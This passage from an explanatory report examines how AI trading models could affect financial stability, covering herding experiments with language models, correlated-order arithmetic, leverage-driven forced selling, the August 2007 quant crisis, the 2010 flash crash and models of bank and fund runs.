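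Foucault described a similar problem in venture capital, drawing on a study by a former doctoral student at HEC Paris. Investors who relied heavily on data were better at picking successful start-ups, but they tended to avoid radically new ones because their algorithms needed similar past projects to learn from.

### Quick prices and the distant future

A share price combines forecasts of earnings at every horizon, so better short-term forecasts and worse long-term ones have opposite effects on how informative it is. Dessaint and colleagues regard the net effect as ambiguous. Bai and colleagues' finding that price informativeness rose most at horizons of three and five years and the evidence that analysts' long-term forecasts deteriorated can both be right, because most of the rise came before 1990 and the deterioration came later. Some investors may also do long-term research that never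 appears in analysts' published forecasts.

Most of a share's value usually comes from payments expected far in the future. If a company's payments to shareholders grow by 4% a year and investors require a return of 8%, payments over the next two years make up only about 7% of its value, while payments more than five years away make up 83%. Traders could price every quarterly report correctly within a second and still badly misjudge what the company is worth. If they cut their forecast of long-run growth from 4% to 3%, the shares would lose about a fifth of their value.

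Poor long-term information can also affect how much companies invest. *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment* reports that firms with long-term projects invest more when investors' long-term information improves, especially if their managers focus on the current share price. Worse information could therefore lead a mining company to invest less, since a new mine may take nine or ten years to produce cash, by Foucault's estimate.

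The danger for financial stability is that errors about the distant future build up for years and are then corrected all at once. Something like this happened around 2000. Bai and colleagues' three-year measure dropped at the end of the Nasdaq boom, when many highly valued companies turned out to have low earnings. The problem was that investors had misjudged earnings several years away, not that they reacted slowly to daily news.

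Long-term research also gives some investors a reason to buy in a crash. An investor who is confident that a share is worth $44 will want to buy if forced selling pushes the price down to $30, whereas a trader whose program forecasts only the next hour may have no reason to. If cheap data have reduced the number of long-term researchers, prices might have to fall further before enough buyers appear. This is an inference from the research on forecasting, and none of these studies tested it in an actual crash. Foucault raised a related concern about liquidity. AI requires large fixed investments, so a few firms could gain a lasting information advantage, which may make other traders less willing to trade with them.

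Prices that poorly reflect companies' long-term prospects create bargains, which should eventually attract investors back to long-term research, but the reward comes slowly. A share worth 20% more than its price earns an investor an extra 20% if the market corrects the error within a year, but less than 4% a year if the correction takes five. A fund whose clients can withdraw their money every quarter may not be able to wait five years.

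## How similar models could make investors trade alike

A fall in share prices stops when enough investors want to buy. If most of them use similar models, they may all want to sell at the same time, and prices have to fall further before anyone buys. Laboratory experiments have produced mixed evidence on how likely this is. In one, language models copied other traders less often than finance professionals did. In another, models that read the same false commentary pushed the price much further from the asset's value than random trading did. Nobody has yet measured whether AI agents trade alike in a live market.

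### Three meanings of herding

If 50 funds sell shares in the same retailer on the same morning, they could have quite different reasons, though many people would call this herding.

Investors may trade alike because they copy one another, which is herding in the strict sense. For example, a manager concludes from her own research that a company's shares are cheap, but sees others selling, decides that they must know something, and sells too. Copying can be sensible, because other people's trades contain information. But once most managers ignore their own research, their trades add no new information, and a few early mistakes can mislead everyone.

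The funds may instead be reacting to the same news. After a profit warning, 50 analysts who never look at each other's trades could all decide to sell, which economists call spurious herding. If the news is true and the analysts have understood it, the price should fall.

The funds may also trade alike because they hold the same positions. If one popular signal led all 50 to buy the retailer, a loss elsewhere could make them all sell it to raise cash, even without any news about the company. Such crowding can go unnoticed for years and matters most when losses force funds to sell.

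Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, use the strict definition of herding, in which traders copy one another, and point out that much of the recent discussion of AI uses a broader one. Regulators worry mainly that similar models will react alike or choose the same shares. Two funds running the same model could do both without knowing about each other, so evidence that AI rarely copies other traders addresses only part of this concern.

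### The monoculture argument

Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey warned in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020) that as more firms adopted deep learning, the financial system could become more uniform and interconnected, and therefore more fragile. Gensler chaired the SEC from 2021 to 2025, and in speeches there he extended the warning to base models, the large general-purpose models that firms adapt for their own use. Many firms might come to depend on only a few of them.

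Models can become alike at several points:

- Firms buy data from the same vendors, and language models learn from much the same public text.
- Developers read the same research and train their models towards similar goals. Gu and colleagues found that even quite different methods relied on largely the same signals.
- Firms rent models and computing from the same suppliers, so one faulty update can reach all of them at once.
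- Firms that adapt the same base model may all inherit its errors.

Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) described an extreme form of the fear, in which large investors worldwide rely on AI-driven algorithms and trillions of dollars move together.

When many firms use the same model, each may have chosen it sensibly. Suppose 11 funds each use a different model, and each model is right 60% of the time about whether a share will rise. If the models' errors are independent, the majority of the funds is right about 75% of the time. If all 11 funds then switch to the same better model, which is right 65% of the time, each fund's forecasts improve. But the funds now make the same mistakes, so the majority is right only 65% of the time.

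Language models seem to share mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of more than 350 models that found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers, and another in which agreement grew as the models became more capable. However, both tests used fixed questions, where shared errors don't affect prices.

### The arithmetic of similar orders

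A small amount of similarity between traders can have a large effect on their combined order. Let each of *N* traders place an order that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ, with purchases counted as positive and sales as negative. Let ρ be the correlation between any two traders' orders, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the combined order is the sum of the *N* individual variances and the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances between traders:

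*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ² = *N*σ²[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

As the number of traders grows, the correlation between their orders soon accounts for most of the variance of the combined order, because 100 traders have 100 variances but 9,900 covariances. The table gives the standard deviation of the combined order when σ = 1.

| Correlation between traders | 100 traders | 10,000 traders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
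| 0.01 | 14 | 1,005 |
| 0.05 | 24 | 2,238 |
| 0.3 | 55 | 5,478 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

Unrelated orders mostly cancel. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 traders produce a typical combined order of about 55 instead of 10. If an order of 10 moves the price by 0.2% and the effect is proportional, an order of 55 moves it by 1.1%. Adding traders does not help much either. Divide the combined order by *N* to get the average order, and its variance is

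(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

The left-hand term shrinks as the number of traders grows, but ρσ², which Ross and colleagues call a floor, stays the same.

The formula does not distinguish between good trades and bad ones. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, everyone buying it is helpful. Ross and colleagues therefore split each order into two parts. One part responds to the gap between price and value. The remainder might reflect a recent price trend or the tone of a news story. Correlation in the remainder is dangerous because it can push the price away from value.

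Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) derived a similar floor for extreme losses in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their model, adding more agents built on the same base model cannot reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a certain level. They also considered agents that defer to one another more under stress, which start to move together even without a shared fault. The result is mathematical, and they describe their numbers as illustrative. The size of the floor in a real market depends on ρ, which they did not estimate.

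### Do language models copy other traders?

Seung Jung Lee also worked with Hansen on the main experiment supporting the other side of the argument. They gave language models the task from a 2009 study by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, in which 32 finance professionals traded a single imaginary asset.

In this trading game, an asset starts at a price of 50 and turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Traders act one at a time, and each can see all earlier trades and has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A market maker adjusts the price after each trade. In one version, the price always reflects everything that past trades reveal, so traders do best by following their own signals. In the other version, the market maker does not know whether there is any news about the asset and adjusts the price too slowly, so copying earlier traders can be profitable.

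In the 2025 paper, the models followed their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models' percentages are averages across four models, whose individual results vary a great deal, according to Hansen and Lee's conference slides of the same title (2026).

| Trader | Followed own signal when the price reflected past trades | Followed own signal when the price adjusted too slowly |
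|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 45.7% | 50.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.7% | 100% |
| Nova Pro | 38.3% | 89.5% |
| Average of the four models | 61.0% | 97.4% |

Two of the four models scored below the professionals in the first version. These two often followed one of the two signals and declined to trade on the other. None of the four ever followed the crowd against its own signal, while the professionals did so in about 5% to 6% of decisions.

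The models avoided copying earlier traders because they ignored the earlier trades, which was often a mistake. In one session of the second version, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, which would have been right if there had been no earlier trades. But a trader with a signal knew that 95% of the others had one too. If the remaining 5% traded at random, each purchase was about 2.3 times as likely when the asset was worth 100 as when it was worth nothing. With three more purchases than sales, the odds that the asset was worth 100 were about 11.5 to 1, and a bad signal reduced them only to about 5 to 1. The asset was worth about 83 even after a bad signal, so a trader should have bought it at 62 after either signal.

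When Hansen and Lee prompted the models to make optimal decisions, the models followed their own signals in only 19% of decisions. They made the same trade whatever the signal in 59%, and profitably followed the crowd in 47%. Their average expected profit was almost four times as high as in the main experiment. A trading firm would probably choose the instructions that earned more, so this result is a better guide to commercial systems than the main experiment's low rate of copying.

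Another variation suggests how models might come to share errors. When green stood for good news and red for bad, the models followed their signals in 99% of decisions. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, the models followed their signals in only 51% of decisions and traded directly against them in 25%. They had apparently learned the usual meanings of the colours from human writing, so other models trained on similar text might make the same mistakes.

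### Markets made up of language models

Hansen and Lee could judge each decision in their experiment on its own. Other researchers have put several models in one market to see what happens to the price.

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market in which eight agents traded a share worth $28. All of them ran on GPT-4o, but they had different written instructions, such as to act as a market maker, a speculator or an optimist. The agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money. When the market opened at $14, the price rose towards $28, but when it opened at $56, the price was still far above $28 after 15 rounds.

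The design may explain part of that difference, since two of the eight agents were optimists and none were pessimists. Lopez-Lira warns that agents with similar models and prompts could respond alike and destabilise a market. The reported results do not measure how closely the agents' responses were correlated, although later work, including the survey by Ren and colleagues, treats the correlation as a finding. The simulation does show that one base model can produce very different traders when the instructions differ.

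Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied bubbles with a forecasting game that economists had earlier run with people. Six agents advise pension funds on an asset that pays an average dividend of 3 per period, while cash earns 5%. In each of 50 periods, every agent forecasts the next price. The current price is then

*P* = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The asset is worth 3 / 0.05 = 60. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 100, the price is 98.1, so an overoptimistic forecast nearly comes true. The agents earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price, and they never see one another's forecasts.

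Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, at first with six copies of the same model in each market. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Four models produced a bubble every time, and a fifth model did so in 40% of its runs. Five of the six human groups also produced one. In some of these markets the price rose almost to the game's limit of 1,000. The other ten models never produced a bubble. Three of them, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Google's Gemini Flash, kept the price at or very near 60.

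Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market. Only two of the six had produced bubbles on their own, yet bubbles formed in about half of the 50 runs. Some appeared after a long calm period. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, both in this market, could not have kept forecasting 60, because the price could not otherwise have risen as high as it did.

To find out how Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini change their behaviour, the researchers placed each in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a smaller model that reliably produced bubbles. Both began by forecasting a price of 60 and then switched to following the trend. Gemini 3 Flash worked out what the other agents were likely to forecast, and it earned an average of 536 points a period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. Compared with markets made up of six copies of Qwen3-14B, bubbles grew and burst faster with Gemini 3 Flash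 and more slowly with GPT-5 Mini.

These results only partly support the monoculture argument. The calmest markets contained six copies of one model, and they were calm because that model's forecast was correct. Mixing models made the outcome harder to predict. The game also makes bubbles more attractive than they are in real markets, because it rewards accurate price forecasts and nobody loses savings when the price collapses. Some of the more advanced models recognised the original experiment from their training text, and Gemini 3 Flash's answers sometimes referred to the price formula, which it had not been given. Even so, a similar switch to trend-following is plausible in real markets, where a fund manager who knows that a share is overpriced may still buy it if the price seems likely to rise for another month.

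### More capable models, more similar errors

Ross and colleagues tested whether more capable language models trade more alike. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's orders explained by the gap between price and value, then measured how closely what remained correlated between each pair of models. The correlation was higher in pairs of more capable models. A capability score from general-knowledge tests, together with whether the two models came from the same company, explained 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs.

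Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If that result holds more widely, the common advice to use models from several vendors will help less than people hope. Hariom Tatsat of Barclays gave this advice at the Atlanta Fed conference, because models from a single vendor may make the same errors. Suppose 100 funds are split equally among ten vendors, and funds with the same vendor have a correlation of 0.9. The standard deviation of the combined order is 30 if funds with different vendors are uncorrelated, and 60 if they have a correlation of 0.3. If all 100 funds use one vendor, it is 95.

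In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, the average order of a very large group of models would still have had about half the variance of a single model's order. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the models' errors, meaning the part of their orders that does not respond to value. The evidence that this correlation rises with capability is weaker. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, and each model was in six pairs, so the usual significance tests overstate how certain the result is. Weak models may also give erratic answers, which would lower their correlation with every other model. Even if the correlation does rise, the market need not become riskier, because the variance that remains after averaging many models is ρσ², the correlation multiplied by the variance of a single model's error, and better models may make smaller errors.

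Ross and colleagues also ran a simulated market in which language models gradually replaced traders who placed random orders. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price stayed closer to the value as the number of language models increased. All the models in a given market were the same, but their agreement helped keep the price near the value because they had accurate information.

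The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of commentary in each round, all wrongly stating that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. The models tended to sell when they should have bought. With only language models in the market, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the value as with random traders alone. Only 42% to 68% of orders, depending on the model, moved the price in the right direction, compared with all of them when the commentary was neutral.

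This is good evidence that a shared false source can make agreement harmful rather than helpful. It is weaker evidence of how often that would happen, because the commentary was unanimous and constant, and included an instruction to the agents to trade on the lower estimate. Real news is rarely like that, although a convincing fake report might be for an hour.

### The 6% tipping point

Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, told the Atlanta Fed conference in May 2026 about a model that he and his colleagues were still running. In it, AI systems watch whole markets in real time and adapt to what they see. Kedrosky said that once these systems made up about 6% of the market, or even less, trading converged rapidly and a series of crises followed.

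Kedrosky did not describe the assumptions behind the 6% figure, and tipping points in such models can depend heavily on how strongly traders react to one another. The figure is a hypothesis until other researchers can examine the work, so it can't yet serve as a safety limit.

Kedrosky also gave an example from prediction markets, where people can bet on whether a politician will say a certain word. Bettors tended to overestimate the chances, so betting "no" on everything was profitable. About two hours after *The Wall Street Journal* reported this, Kedrosky said, many new AI-written programs were placing the same bets. The example illustrates how fast traders can now crowd into a strategy. Here, though, the crowding removed a pricing mistake, and Kedrosky did not report a crash.

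### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the information they gave the agents. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a private signal, so models that rely on it will often disagree, whereas Ross and colleagues gave everyone the same commentary, so models that rely on it will agree. A tendency to rely on information in the prompt could produce both results. It would also explain why, in an experiment described by Ren and colleagues, models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a company report, even a fake one.

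Real trading firms have both private and public information. Haoyang Liu, in a discussion also titled *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, asked what would count as private information for a language model, since almost everything available to it is public. If very little does, the experiments with shared information are closer to reality. Liu also noted that the results for humans date from before 2009, and suggested that the professionals who help train AI models may have taught the models not to herd.

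The number of different models also affects market stability, but not in a consistent direction. Identical agents stabilised markets when they judged the asset's value correctly, and destabilised them when they shared a false belief or extrapolated a trend. In *Machine Spirits*, a market with a mix of models was calmer than some single-model markets and more volatile than others.

Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In one of Hansen and Lee's variations, the models followed their own signals in 90% of decisions when told to act as a human and 54% when told to act as a robo-adviser, an automated investment service. Two firms with the same base model could therefore trade quite differently if they gave it different instructions. Firms could also trade alike despite using different models if they all asked for the highest short-term profit.

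These experiments leave out most of what makes a real market dangerous or safe. Each has one asset and no borrowed money, and none includes human investors who might step in to buy. The models they used, the most recent from early 2026, have since been overtaken. A standard statistical measure of herding, named after the economists Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, checks whether investors trade a share in the same direction more often than they would by chance. According to Ren and colleagues, no study in their November 2026 survey had applied it to live trading by AI agents. Even if someone did, the measure alone could not distinguish copying from a common reaction to news.

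### Do firms compete by being different?

The main reply to the monoculture argument is that investment firms have a strong reason to use different models, because an advantage shrinks as more traders share it. A fund that discovers its rivals have the same model should look for another.

Firms also have more ways to differ than they used to. Thierry Foucault told the Atlanta Fed conference that one online marketplace offers more than 4,000 alternative data sets of very different types. He expected fund managers' signals to become more varied, even if they use the same algorithm, unless they all choose the same data sets. He had not finished his research on this. He also described an opposite effect, in which trading algorithms produce market data that other algorithms learn from, and the market could become partly self-referential.

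Competition probably keeps firms' most profitable signals different, but it does less to create variety in other parts of the business. A fund may guard its forecasting model and still rent the same language model as everyone else to summarise the news, because building its own would cost too much. Ross and colleagues point out that each firm wants the most capable model available, even if all of them would be better off with more variety. Managers also worry about their reputations, since a manager who loses money along with everyone else is easier to forgive than one who loses it alone.

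Funds that trade differently on ordinary days may still trade alike on a bad one. Suppose the orders of any two of 100 funds have a correlation of 0.02 on 249 trading days a year and 0.6 on the remaining day, when a frightening report appears and the funds' language models all produce the same assessment of it. If each fund's order has a standard deviation of 1, the combined order has a standard deviation of 17 on an ordinary day and 78 on the bad one. The correlation averaged over the year is still only about 0.02, so a firm comparing its past trades with a rival's would find almost no sign of the risk.

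## How automated selling can deepen a market fall

Similar trades do the most damage when the funds making them have borrowed money, because those funds may have to sell as prices fall even if their own models forecast a rebound. This problem is much older than computers, but automated trading can make it worse by speeding up the sales and bunching them together.

### From a loss to a forced sale

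Suppose a fund has $20 million of its own capital and borrows $80 million. It buys $100 million of shares, so its leverage is five. If the shares fall by 4%, the assets are worth $96 million, the debt is still $80 million and the capital has shrunk to $16 million. Leverage has risen to six. To return to five, the fund can own only $80 million of shares, so it sells $16 million, four times its loss, and repays that much debt.

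A fund that wants to keep its leverage at *L* must sell *L* − 1 dollars of shares for every dollar it loses. The sale equals the loss at a leverage of two and is nine times the loss at a leverage of ten.

A forced sale usually results from lenders' terms or a fund's own risk limits. *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability* points out that investors in this position have to sell even when they believe nothing about the assets justifies it. If only one fund is in trouble, other investors can buy the shares it sells at a small discount. But when prices fall generally, many funds exceed their limits at once, and their sales make prices fall again.

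Suppose a group of funds with a leverage of five owns $100 billion of shares, and bad news lowers prices by 4%. The table shows the further falls if each $10 billion of forced sales lowers prices by 1%, and if it lowers them by 2%.

| Stage | Price fall if $10 billion of sales costs 1% | Price fall if it costs 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| First forced sale ($16 billion) | 1.6% | 3.2% |
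| Second forced sale | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Third forced sale | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| All later sales | under 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Total fall | 6.2% | 10.8% |

Doubling the effect of each sale roughly triples the extra fall, from 2.2 percentage points to 6.8. Each fall equals the previous one multiplied by (*L* − 1) × *A* × *k*, where *A* is the funds' assets before that fall and *k* is the fraction by which each dollar of sales lowers the price. The falls get smaller while this product is below 1, but if it is above 1 they get larger until outside buyers appear or the funds have sold enough to bring the product down.

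Lenders can add to the selling. Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, summarise the economist Markus Brunnermeier's argument that lower prices and higher volatility lead lenders to demand more collateral. If the lenders in the first example cut the permitted leverage from five to four after the 4% fall, the fund would have to sell $32 million of shares instead of $16 million. Brunnermeier put American mortgage losses at about the amount that investors lose when the US stock market falls by 2% or 3%, and used such spirals to explain how losses of that size could set off the credit crisis of 2007–08.

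The same arithmetic applies when people make the trades, but a manager who breaches a limit can ask the lender for another day or sell slowly. A program that enforces the limit sells at once, and if hundreds of funds have similar limits, their orders reach the market together.

### Why liquidity disappears when sellers need it

The second column of price falls in the table is often closer to what happens in a crisis, because market makers buy less when volatility rises. A market maker that buys from a seller has to hold the shares until another buyer arrives, and loses money if the price keeps falling. Suppose the firm will hold only as many shares as could lose $1 million in a typical day. It can hold $100 million of shares when they move by 1% a day, but only $25 million when they move by 4%, so it may have to sell just as others want to sell to it. Investment funds that limit their volatility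 may also have to sell when volatility rises, even if they have not lost anything.

Prices can crash without any bad news. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues describe a theory by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang in which being present all the time is expensive for market makers. They therefore keep only enough capacity for ordinary days, and a sudden rush of sell orders overwhelms it. Other investors will buy the rest only at a much lower price.

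### Markets that the model has never seen

Forecasts are also least reliable in a crisis, when market conditions may fall outside the range of the training data. Suppose the most volatile day in a regression tree's training data had a volatility of 3%. If volatility reaches 8%, the tree groups that day with the most volatile days in its training data and forecasts the average of what followed them. A neural network would extend its fitted curve to 8% and might forecast almost anything.

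People trust a model more the longer it performs well in normal times, but it has learned least about rare events. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, calls this wrong-way risk. In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he writes, "When AI is needed the most, it knows the least". Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, also warn that models limited by historical data handle unforeseen extremes poorly and could encourage excessive risk-taking. They rank this below the speed of AI and the similarity of models as a source of risk.

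Adding old crashes to the training data helps only a little, because there are few of them and the next one will involve different funds, lenders and official responses. Trading by other firms' models is also part of the market, and it changes as more firms adopt such models. In 2007, quantitative funds, which choose trades with computer models, were surprised mainly by the behaviour of other quantitative funds.

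### August 2007: similar funds sell together

From August 6 to August 9, 2007, some of the most successful equity hedge funds in history reported record losses. According to press reports that Khandani and Lo quote, a key fund at Renaissance Technologies had lost 8.7% so far in August. Highbridge's Statistical Opportunities Fund was down 18% by August 8, and the largest fund at Tykhe Capital had lost about 20%. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30% in a week.

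Most of the affected funds were supposed to be safe from a fall in the market because they bought some shares and sold others short. But this protects a fund only if its positions do not move against it as a group. A fund with $1 billion of capital might own $4 billion of shares and have sold another $4 billion short. If a second fund with the same positions has to close them quickly, it will sell the shares both funds own, pushing their prices down 2%, and buy back the shares both have sold short, pushing their prices up 2%. The first fund then loses $80 million on each side, or 16% of its capital in total, while the market as a whole may hardly move.

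Khandani and Lo's "unwind hypothesis" is that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had to raise cash or reduce its borrowing, perhaps because of losses in an unrelated market, and that its trades caused losses at funds with similar positions. Those funds then cut their own borrowing, which caused further losses. Prices recovered much of the lost ground on August 10, as would be expected if forced trades rather than news had moved them. Funds that had already closed their positions missed the rebound.

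Because hedge funds keep their positions secret, Khandani and Lo could only test the idea indirectly. They simulated simple long-short portfolios based on five well-known signals. Three were value signals, which compared a company's share price with its book value, earnings or cash flow, and two measured momentum in its share price or earnings. The three value portfolios lost money steadily in July, before the crisis week, which suggests that someone had begun to sell. Five-minute price data also suggested a short burst of selling on the morning of August 1 and a longer one from the opening on August 6 until about 1 p.m.

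Khandani and Lo also simulated a basic market-making strategy, which bought shares that had just fallen relative to others and sold those that had risen. It made money before and after the crisis week but lost heavily during it, because price moves continued instead of reversing. They concluded that market makers, possibly including high-frequency hedge funds, began withdrawing money on August 8. The simulation is good evidence that supplying liquidity had become unprofitable at short horizons, but weaker evidence about who stopped supplying it. Khandani and Lo called their hypotheses speculative and asked readers to be sceptical.

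The funds' risk models had underestimated the danger. Khandani and Lo's earlier *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* quotes David Viniar, then Goldman Sachs's finance chief, describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, nobody would expect even one such move in the lifetime of the universe, so the models' estimates of risk must have been wrong. Matthew Rothman, an investment bank analyst, wrote that the models had not allowed for quantitative funds becoming an asset class of their own and spreading losses to one another.

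Computers chose most of the positions, and similar formulas had probably led the funds to similar shares. But the funds sold because they had borrowed, and the first seller probably needed cash and was not acting on a forecast. This was not a case of modern machine learning. Khandani and Lo could trace the main pattern with five signals simple enough for a finance student to calculate.

### 6 May 2010: twenty minutes of missing buyers

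The flash crash of May 6, 2010 was much faster, and it began with an order rather than a loss. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with markets already nervous, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index. The company owned shares and wanted to protect itself against a fall.

One firm used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to the joint CFTC and SEC report. This rule was flawed because trading volume does not measure the number of willing buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900. If nervous traders then pass contracts among themselves and volume rises to 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though there are no new buyers.

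High-frequency firms passed E-mini contracts among themselves. According to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 p.m. these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds. Offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

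At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. But the fall had already spread to individual shares, because some traders had been buying cheap E-minis and selling the underlying shares or funds that track the index. Sell orders for shares and funds, including many that small investors had set to trigger automatically after a fall, found few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08, the E-mini was nearly back at its earlier level.

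Kirilenko and colleagues, some of whom had worked at the CFTC, studied every E-mini trade that more than 15,000 accounts made from May 3 to 6. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because, on the three days before the crash, these accounts traded constantly but held few contracts at any one time. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than about 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. The professionals who normally absorb such an excess had far too little capacity to do so.

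The same study found no change in how high-frequency accounts traded as prices fell. Over a second or two, they normally bought as prices rose and sold as prices fell, so trading the same way in a crash did little to support prices. They bought contracts in the early minutes, then sold about 2,000 of them just before the pause, as prices dropped sharply. The slower market makers changed their behaviour, but they held on to their purchases until after the pause. Neither group was obliged to keep buying.

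Researchers disagree about how much the mutual fund company's order was to blame. The data firm Nanex argued that the program only offered contracts for others to take and never sold directly to waiting buyers. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that it did both, in about equal amounts. In 2015, US prosecutors added another possible cause when they charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel.

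Algorithms played a larger part here than in 2007. One program placed the large order, others passed contracts back and forth, and a third kind triggered small investors' sales. But as in 2007, this was not modern machine learning. The program that placed the large order followed one written rule, and anyone who read it could have foreseen the problem. A learning program rewarded for selling at a good price might well have sold more slowly.

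### Has machine learning caused a crash since?

Recent warnings about AI still rely on older episodes. In August 2026, Danielsson cited as precedents the October 1987 crash, when programs sold as prices fell, along with August 2007 and "several recent flash crashes". He did not attribute any of them to machine learning. India's securities regulator barred the trading firm Jane Street from the country's markets in 2025, alleging that it had manipulated an index. The regulator did not allege that a machine-learning model had destabilised trading.

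Investigators would also find it harder to attribute a market fall to machine learning than to explain the 2010 order. Exchange records show which account sold and when, but to find out why a machine-learning model sold, investigators would need the version in use at the time and the data it received. They might have to rerun the model to see what it would have done at other prices.

### Danielsson's argument: run or stay

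Danielsson worries mainly about the decision every bank and fund faces when a shock hits, and less about share trading. Each can stay, by keeping its investments and continuing to lend, or run, by selling assets and withdrawing money. Staying is better if the shock passes, but if a crisis follows, it is better to run before everyone else.

A bank can have reason to run even when it thinks a crisis is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that running costs a bank $1 million whether or not there is a crisis, because it sells at a small discount. Staying earns $1 million if there is no crisis and loses $30 million if there is one. If *p* is the probability of a crisis, staying earns (1 − *p*) − 30*p* on average, in millions of dollars. This is better than losing $1 million only if *p* is below 2/31, or about 6.5%, so a bank that puts the probability at 10% should still run.

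The probability of a crisis depends on what other banks will do, since their withdrawals can cause one. Human managers read different reports, hold meetings and decide to withdraw at different times, which gives central banks time to offer loans and calm the market. AI systems that watch the same data could all decide to withdraw within seconds. Danielsson adds that they need not communicate to do this. When one system sells, prices move, and the others treat the move as news and sell too. If they keep learning from the results, they may in effect train one another to run.

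Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, put the argument into a game-theoretic model and conclude that AI makes crises faster and more severe by amplifying existing weaknesses, such as leverage and shortages of liquidity. VoxEU's *AI financial crises* states that stress that once took days or weeks to develop could now develop in minutes or hours. According to Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, turning the systems off could cause more disruption than it prevents, because financial firms will depend on them to function.

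Danielsson accepts the main counterargument, that the same speed can stop a crisis. A system that classifies a shock as minor will stay in the market and may buy what others are selling, and if most systems do so, the fall ends sooner. On this view, AI would make small shocks matter less and the rare large ones harder to stop.

A fast crash may also do less harm than a slow one. In 2010, prices recovered in less than half an hour, before the losses could bring down banks. Much of the financial system still works more slowly than that. In Danielsson's timetable, margin calls arrive over hours to days, and official help over days to weeks. He also writes that the underlying weaknesses take years to build up. A central bank that limits leverage during those years reduces the damage from a run at any speed.

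The argument also depends on AI systems reaching the same conclusion and having the authority to act on it. Danielsson says bank treasuries, which manage liquidity, are already among the largest users of AI in banking. But a treasurer who uses AI for forecasts can still make the final decision. The language models in Hansen and Lee's herding experiment rarely copied other traders, which suggests a run is not inevitable, but they traded only one asset and were under no pressure to get out before others.

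### The ECB redemption experiment

In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues directly tested the choice between running and staying. They built a game in which investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. Such withdrawals, called redemptions, can force a real fund to sell its shares quickly.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can choose to redeem. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that amount the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it sells in a hurry, and the remaining investors bear the cost. If *W* investors redeem, each investor who stays receives

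2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

where *θ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. Suppose *θ* is 0.6. If nobody else redeems, staying pays 1.2, which is better than 1. If 20 others redeem, it pays exactly 1, and if all 29 others do, only 0.79. Staying is therefore sensible only if enough others stay. When *θ* is below 0.5, everyone should redeem whatever the others do, and when it is above about 0.77, everyone should stay.

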